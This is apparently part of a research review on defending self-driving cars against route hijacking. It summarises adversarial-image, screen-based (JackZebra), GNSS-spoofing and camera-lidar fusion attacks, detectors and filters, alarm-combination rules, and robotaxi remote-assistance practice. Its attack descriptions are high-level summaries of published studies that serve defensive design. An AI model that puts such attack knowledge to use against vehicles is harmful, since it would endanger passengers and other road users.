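A modular design doesn't guarantee protection if its modules rely on the same kind of network as an end-to-end model. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image changes invisible to people made both modular and end-to-end agents drive worse. Changes designed for one model also worked on others that used Transformers, a common type of neural network. The attack aimed to cause dangerous driving, so the results don't show that an attacker could choose the vehicle's destination.

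### Filtering the camera image

A defender can try to weaken the attacker's picture before it reaches the network, instead of retraining the network. Local gradient smoothing tones down the parts of an image where brightness or colour changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. Pictures designed to mislead networks often contain many such changes.

In the revised version of their paper, Sun and colleagues tested this filter with TCP on 14 hijack routes. Thirteen hijacks succeeded without the filter and nine with it. With so few routes, the difference could partly be chance. If the filter made no difference and four routes changed outcome at random, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

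The filter protected route integrity even less than these figures suggest. In the four additional failures, the victims had already completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route. On routes as short as those in the main experiment, that leaves at most about 3.5 metres. It is more useful to count the routes on which the attacker led the victim to the destination or almost to it, and that count was 13 of 14 with or without the filter.

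The filter also left much of the picture's sharp detail in place. The changes between neighbouring pixels, called gradients, were still 10.3 times as strong in the picture as in the background. A stronger setting might remove more detail, but it could also remove the sharp edges of lane markings and the lettering on signs. The filter added 10.7 milliseconds per image, about a fifth of the time available at 20 images per second.

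An adaptive attack could use pictures with softer edges, so a fair test would let the attacker redesign the pictures with the filter in place. The test would also measure how well the filtered agent drives without an attacker.

### Detecting an altered image

A detector can raise an alarm without changing the image. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes one for cars with three cameras whose views overlap. A small network compares the three views with one another and with those from a twentieth of a second earlier, because an attack may make the views inconsistent or cause a sudden change between images.

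The researchers first tested two end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA against three kinds of interference: blurred images, added ghost objects and added coloured strips. In the worst case, the driving score fell by more than 99%. Altering about two images per second was enough to cause collisions or make a car run a red light. Interfuser generally did better than Transfuser, which the researchers attribute to its separate safety controller.

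These tests used a single route. Interfuser scored 74 out of 100 without an attack because it drove too slowly and ran out of time, but it scored 100 in some attacked runs, so small differences in score mean little. The car still completed its whole route in 30 of the 36 attacked runs. The interference made driving dangerous but usually didn't send the car off its route, which is almost the opposite of what JackZebra does.

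The detector, also called AD2, classified each set of images as clean or as affected by one of the three attacks. The table shows how often it and three other detectors were correct.

| Detector | Clean | Blur | Ghost objects | Coloured strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| LAP4 | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| CyberDet | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

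CoP looks for unusual images without learning what each attack looks like. Its 100% score for coloured strips is misleading, because it also labelled nearly all the clean images and all the ghost-object images as coloured strips. LAP4 measures how sharp an image is, so it works well against blur. CyberDet and AD2 both learned from examples of the attacks, but AD2 used about a twentieth as many parameters as CyberDet.

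AD2 scored perfectly on 4,450 test examples from a route it hadn't trained on, but the test used the same three attacks as training, so it doesn't show how the detector would respond to a new one. The test also had too few clean examples to establish a low false alarm rate. Zero errors in 1,780 clean examples is still consistent with a rate of about 0.17%, which at 20 checks per second would mean about two false alarms a minute if errors were independent.

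JackZebra would be hard for this kind of detector to catch. The screen is a real object, so overlapping cameras see the same picture from slightly different angles, and the screen moves naturally from one image to the next. The most obvious inconsistency would come when the attacker changes the picture, but ordinary advertising screens change too. Training AD2 on JackZebra's pictures might help, provided the clean examples included plenty of harmless screens.

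Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. They argue that adapting the attacks to it would be difficult because the attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. An attacker using a screen doesn't have this limitation because they can choose every pixel. Sahu and colleagues also leave the response to an alarm for future work, so their results cover detection but not whether the car would then reach its destination.

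### Pushes that a car should follow

Some steady pushes are legitimate. A row of traffic cones may guide a car to the left for 100 metres, a detour sign may send it down a different street, and a police officer may wave it straight on where its route turns right. A network trained to ignore every visual cue that conflicts with the route would resist JackZebra, but it would also ignore these legitimate cues and drive into the roadworks.

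Ignoring screens on other vehicles wouldn't solve the problem, because the driving model would also miss the lit arrows that some roadworks lorries carry on the back to tell traffic to change lanes. Erasing the whole vehicle from the image, as SEEK+ does to recognise a street, would be worse, because the model has to see the vehicle to avoid hitting it.

Training could instead use pairs of scenes that teach the difference. In one pair, only an advertisement on the car ahead changes, and the correct plan stays the same. In another, the lorry's arrow changes from left to right, and the correct plan changes with it. The window penalty would then apply to a steady move to the left behind the advertisement, but not behind the lorry when its arrow points left. Collecting enough legitimate cues, including rare ones such as hand signals, is difficult, but without them the network could learn a shortcut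 like "ignore anything bright".

Tests also need both hijack and detour scenes. An agent that always followed its stored route would pass every hijack test but fail every detour test, and one that followed every arrow would do the reverse. Researchers should report the two pass rates separately, because an average could hide either failure.

Even a well-trained network can't determine from an image whether somebody has the authority to redirect the car. An attacker can put up a detour sign or wear a yellow jacket, and the car may be right to follow a convincing sign for the moment. It can move over for an arrow or go past a closed turn without changing its destination. Training can improve how the car handles the immediate situation, but a lasting change of route still needs the approval that a route monitor would require.

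## Combining the checks and acting on an alarm

A car that runs several checks needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose it has two checks that each miss 10% of attacks, and it raises an alarm if either one detects a problem. If the checks fail independently, both will miss the same attack only 1% of the time. But if every attack that defeats one check also defeats the other, the car still misses 10% of attacks, the same as with one check.

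Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. If each check misses an attack with probability $p$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss it with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$, a correlation of 0.1 raises the result from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

### How many checks should agree?

Now suppose a car has three independent checks. Each misses 10% of attacks and wrongly reports a problem on 1% of ordinary trips.

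| Checks needed for an alarm | Attacks missed | Ordinary trips with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

The table's case for requiring two checks assumes that every check can detect every attack. Suppose one check compares GNSS with the motion sensors, another compares the street with stored pictures, and a third monitors the route using the gyroscope. In a JackZebra hijack the reported position is true, so only the route monitor can detect the attack, and a rule that needs two reports would miss every such hijack.

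Grouping checks by the attack they can detect makes more sense. The car could raise an alarm when two of its spoofing checks both indicate an attack, or when its route monitor alone has enough evidence. False alarms from the two groups add up, so each group needs a low false-alarm rate.

A cumulative-sum test could also add the scores from several checks, so one strong result could outweigh two weak ones. But if two checks use the same camera, the sum may count the same evidence twice.

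### Deceiving camera and lidar together

Combining sensors protects a car only if at least one of them still gives a correct reading. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption with objects shaped to escape detection by both sensors. In recorded driving scenes, the objects escaped detection more than 90% of the time. A lidar on a real vehicle missed a printed version in 107 of 108 scans, and in a miniature setup the object escaped both sensors 85% to 90% of the time. A simulated car running Apollo hit the object in all 100 runs, but never hit an ordinary object of the same type.

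The researchers knew exactly how the fusion software worked, but their objects also deceived other fusion software about 75% of the time. Keeping the software secret would therefore give only limited protection.

An attacker may not need to deceive both sensors. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) is the source of the attack that Gupta and Passerone describe, in which false lidar data agreed with the camera's view. Because a camera can't measure distance directly, its images gave little basis for rejecting the lidar data. The attack worked against several kinds of fusion and required no knowledge of the perception software.

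Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false objects to the camera and lidar data from 400 recorded scenes. The perception model accepted the false objects 85.5% of the time. The researchers edited the data directly, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be to coordinate the camera and lidar deceptions on a road.

Few researchers have studied attacks of this kind. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found only six that targeted the fusion step. Other studies often recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would stop the attack they describe. The review groups attackers' goals into making the vehicle misidentify objects, miss or invent objects, and misread lanes. It has no category for changing the destination, so its evidence applies only indirectly to route integrity.

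The sensors in these experiments all observe the car's surroundings. Adding a gyroscope, which measures the car's own rotation, would make it harder to hide a hijack that combined a false picture with a false position. For example, the route might turn left while the false picture makes the car go straight on. A false GNSS track that turns left would contradict the gyroscope, and one that goes straight on would leave the authorised route. A car that compares the gyroscope, the GNSS track and the route would find a mismatch in either case. A false track could still pass if it followed different streets from the car but had the same turns.

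Shen and colleagues consider a joint attack on the position estimate and the lane detector impractical today. The lane attacks they reviewed use patterns on the ground, and FusionRipper is unpredictable, so it is hard to know where to place them. JackZebra weakens this argument because its screen moves with the victim's vehicle, though nobody has shown that such a screen can mislead a lane detector while someone spoofs the position.

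### Two models behind one camera

A second network that uses the same camera to check the driving model's plan is independent only if the attacker's picture affects the two networks differently.

SimLingo includes a language model, while TCP is a much smaller network without one. Yet JackZebra succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each, so it succeeded against both on at least 29. Sun and colleagues take the results as evidence that the pictures transfer well between models. However, JackZebra attacked the two agents in separate runs. To defeat a car that used one agent to drive and the other to check, a single screen would have to mislead both at the same moment.

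Networks can also share weaknesses because they share parts. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out that driving systems often reuse general-purpose vision models and inherit their vulnerabilities. Two car makers could train their own driving models and still start from the same vision network.

A side camera would be a better source for the second model, because a screen on the car directly ahead is usually outside the camera's view. Comparing the gyroscope's readings with the authorised route doesn't require a camera. A second model on the front camera may still catch the driving model's ordinary mistakes, but designers shouldn't multiply the two models' miss rates as if they were independent.

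### What false alarms cost a fleet

Suppose a company has 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 20 hours a day. Together they drive 60,000 hours a day, so one false alarm per 1,000 hours means 60 false alarms a day.

The fleet size is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) reported 4,000 in October and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. The table still assumes 20 hours a day.

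| False alarms per car | 3,000 cars | 4,000 cars | 20,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 hours | 6 a day | 8 a day | 40 a day |
| One per 1,000 hours | 60 a day | 80 a day | 400 a day |
| One per 160 hours | 375 a day | 500 a day | 2,500 a day |

The last row is the estimated rate for SEEK+, the street-recognition check, if it waited for three mismatches in a row in sunshine.

Twenty hours of driving a day is probably too high. Waymo said its cars drove over four million miles a week, which is about 190 miles per car per day. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, including stops, each car would drive for less than 13 hours a day, and the 60 false alarms would fall to about 38.

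Staff could easily handle that many alarms. Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or about 1,680 agent-hours a day. At five minutes each, the 60 alarms would take five of those hours. The companies haven't published enough to compare this with the agents' normal workload. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed how often its remote staff step in.

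Alarms that arrive together are harder to handle. If a map error or a jammed satellite signal set off alarms in 200 cars in one city, and all 70 agents were free, the last passengers would wait ten minutes for an agent. In practice the wait would be longer, because many of the agents would already be busy.

Agents also find it hard to stay attentive when attacks are rare. If the fleet suffered one real hijack a month, they would see about 1,800 false alarms for every true one. They would soon learn to dismiss every alarm unless each one came with its evidence, such as the missed turns marked on a map.

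### Choosing a response

The table compares several ways a car can respond to an alarm, for each of the two main attacks. The comparison is based on how the attacks work, not on experiments.

| Response | False satellite position | False picture | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check again | Shows whether the mismatch lasts | May need another junction | A few seconds |
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Possible if lidar, motion sensors and a map can replace GNSS | A camera-driven agent can't drive without its camera | A less accurate position |
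| Return to the authorised route | Requires a corrected position first | Works once the picture is out of view | Little, if the car is still on its route |
| Ask a remote operator | The operator needs evidence besides the reported position | The operator can see the street and the car ahead | Staff time |
| Tell the passenger | May recognise that the street is wrong | May recognise that the street is wrong | Worry or annoyance |
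| Stop | Limits how far the car goes astray | Leaves the car near the attacker | A delayed trip and perhaps a blocked lane |

The car keeps moving while these responses take place. A car travelling at 10 metres per second through 100-metre blocks reaches a junction every ten seconds. If it misses a turn and an operator takes ten seconds to answer, the car will already be at the next junction. It should therefore slow down or call for help after the first suspicious turn, even if it waits for a second suspicious turn before raising a full alarm.

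Ignoring a sensor is risky when the car doesn't know which one is wrong. FusionRipper succeeded partly because Apollo's software rejected the correct lidar reading. Once other evidence shows that GNSS is the false source, the car can rely on its motion sensors and map matching for a while.

After a car has been shown a false picture, returning it to the route is difficult because the driving agent may still be following the screen. The car could first drop back or wait at the side of the road until the vehicle ahead has gone. If that vehicle also waits, the operator has useful evidence.

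A passenger may know something the sensors can't measure, such as whether the car usually goes this way to the station. A short message showing the planned route and the current street would let the passenger answer without being frightened. Delivery vehicles have no passengers, and a passenger who is asleep or new to the city might not be able to help.

### How LD3 brings a car to a stop

LD3, the lane check that Shen and colleagues designed, also includes a response to an alarm. When it detects a mismatch between the lane detector and the position estimate, it can't determine which is wrong. Pulling over would require a reliable position, and driving on would give the attacker more time, so the car stops in its own lane, slowing by 4 metres per second every second.

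Even that requires steering. At 27 metres per second, a typical speed in the highway tests, the car needs about seven seconds and over 90 metres to stop. During this time, the software combines the two sources but gives less weight to whichever places the car further from the middle of its lane. It adds up the recent offsets from each source, giving totals $s_P$ for the position estimate and $s_L$ for the lane detector, and calculates

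$$f_P = \sqrt{\frac{s_P}{s_L}}, \qquad f_L = \sqrt{\frac{s_L}{s_P}}.$$

A Kalman filter treats these as part of each source's uncertainty. If the totals are 4 metres and 1 metre, $f_P$ is 2 and $f_L$ is 0.5. Leaving aside the rest of the calculation, the lane detector gets four times the weight of the position estimate.

In the recorded drives, every attacked car stopped within its lane, although four crossed a lane line before stopping. Stopping was much less safe without the weighting. On one highway recording, over 75% of the attacks still reached the attacker's goal when the car braked but kept steering by the false position. The researchers also ran ten attacks on each of four simulated roads. The distances below are averages of the car's greatest distance from the middle of the lane in each run.

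| Simulated road | LD3 | Braking while steering by the false position | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, low speed | 0.47 m, stopped in lane | 1.69 m, stopped across the line | 7.94 m, left the road |
| Single lane, high speed | 0.69 m, stopped in lane | 1.64 m, stopped across the line | 7.93 m, left the road |
| Straight city street | 0.67 m, stopped in lane | 1.02 m, hit the kerb | 1.84 m, hit a tree or barrier |
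| Curved city street | 0.43 m, stopped in lane | 0.90 m, hit the lane divider | 0.97 m, hit the lane divider |

In the car-park test, the vehicle's largest deviation from the centre averaged 0.36 metres, and it stopped within 0.1 metres of the centre. Without LD3, the researchers had to halt it by remote control before it reached the kerb. The vehicle was moving slowly, so the test provides little evidence about stopping from highway speed.

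The weighting might favour the wrong source after a slow attack. If a false position drifts gradually, the car has time to steer until that position looks centred. The lane detector then correctly reports that the car is off centre, so it has the larger total and gets less weight. The simulator and car-park tests all used the same fast attack as the night drive, so they don't show whether a slow attack would have this effect. The harm would probably be small at low speed, because the car stops quickly.

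A route alarm usually calls for a gentler stop. In a JackZebra hijack the car's position estimate is correct, so the car can pull into a safe place instead of blocking a lane. But if the same driving agent controls the pull-over, the screen may interfere with that manoeuvre too.

### When the attacker wants the car to stop

Stopping ends a diversion, but a thief may only want the vehicle to stand still. A lorry that stops whenever its position looks wrong could be easier to rob than one that keeps driving. In a JackZebra hijack, the attacker is in the vehicle ahead and would already be nearby when the lorry stopped.

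Attackers can exploit some driving systems' caution even without a route alarm. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studies planners so cautious that harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes beside the road, can make them give up or seriously delay a trip. Stopping automatically after every alarm would give attackers another way to exploit this caution.

Provoking a false alarm can be easier than hijacking the car. An attacker who can't spoof a convincing route could make the car's reported position jump, and one who can only jam the signal could exploit a car that stops whenever it loses GNSS. A pattern that misleads the lane detector could set off LD3. In Shen and colleagues' tests of such patterns, cars stopped an average of 0.02 metres from the middle of the lane, which is a good safety result, but the attacker would still have made them stop.

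The rule for combining checks affects this risk, because if any single check can stop the car, the attacker needs to disturb only the weakest one. A safer design would let one check trigger a closer look or a call to an operator, but require stronger evidence to stop the car. The car could also prefer to stop somewhere the attacker didn't choose, such as a busy, well-lit street or a depot. It would still have to stop at once if it could no longer steer safely.

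### What robotaxi operators do now

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. Waymo's remote staff answer requests from the driving system rather than continuously watching the cars, and the system can use or reject their advice. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter that its staff monitor the fleet but assist a particular car only when it requests help. If a hijacked driving agent detects nothing wrong, it won't request help, so a separate route monitor would have to do so.

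That request should also stay open until the monitor or a person has checked the route. According to Waymo's letter, the driving system resolves the vast majority of its own requests before a human agent answers. This saves time when a car is unsure how to pass an obstacle, but a hijacked driving system might cancel a route alarm in the same way.

The companies give their staff different powers. At Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, staff can only offer information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). According to Tesla's letter, its operators can change a car's destination and intermediate stops and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The power to change the destination could help rescue a hijacked car, but someone who took over an operator's account could also use it to redirect the car without deceiving any sensor. Tesla requires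 operators to log in with a hardware security device and another form of identification, and it records what they do.

Most requests don't depend on a fast connection. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad, and says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". If the connection fails, its cars can drive on until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora's lorries make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway, if nobody answers.

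All the companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. The opposite failure also matters for route integrity, because a car that wrongly trusts its own position might reject good advice.

In their letters, Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox don't explain what their vehicles do after leaving an authorised route or losing GNSS. The senator asked about remote staff, so the companies may have safeguards they had no reason to describe.

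### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for vehicles in the European Union, Japan and several other markets, but not in the United States. Manufacturers must manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and show that they have assessed and reduced the risks for each type of vehicle. The regulation's examples of threats include counterfeit GNSS messages, so manufacturers have to consider spoofing. Authenticating messages wouldn't stop JackZebra, however, because it uses a picture on another car rather than a message sent to the vehicle.

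The international standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should identify and manage such risks. Tesla states in its letter that its security framework is certified to this standard. Neither the regulation nor the standard prescribes a route monitor or limits missed hijacks, so protection depends heavily on whether the manufacturer includes route hijacking in its own analysis.

In the United States, Zoox operates under an exemption granted by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting conditions. Zoox also follows California's training rules for remote staff and reports crashes to state and federal authorities. But crash reports wouldn't reveal a smooth trip to the wrong address.

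A voluntary industry guide defines remote assistance as advice and leaves the driving system responsible for each manoeuvre. The auditing company TÜV SÜD checked Waymo's programme against the guide in 2025. Senator Markey plans legislation on remote staff's locations and qualifications, connection delays and reporting. His office's summary of the plan doesn't mention route deviations.
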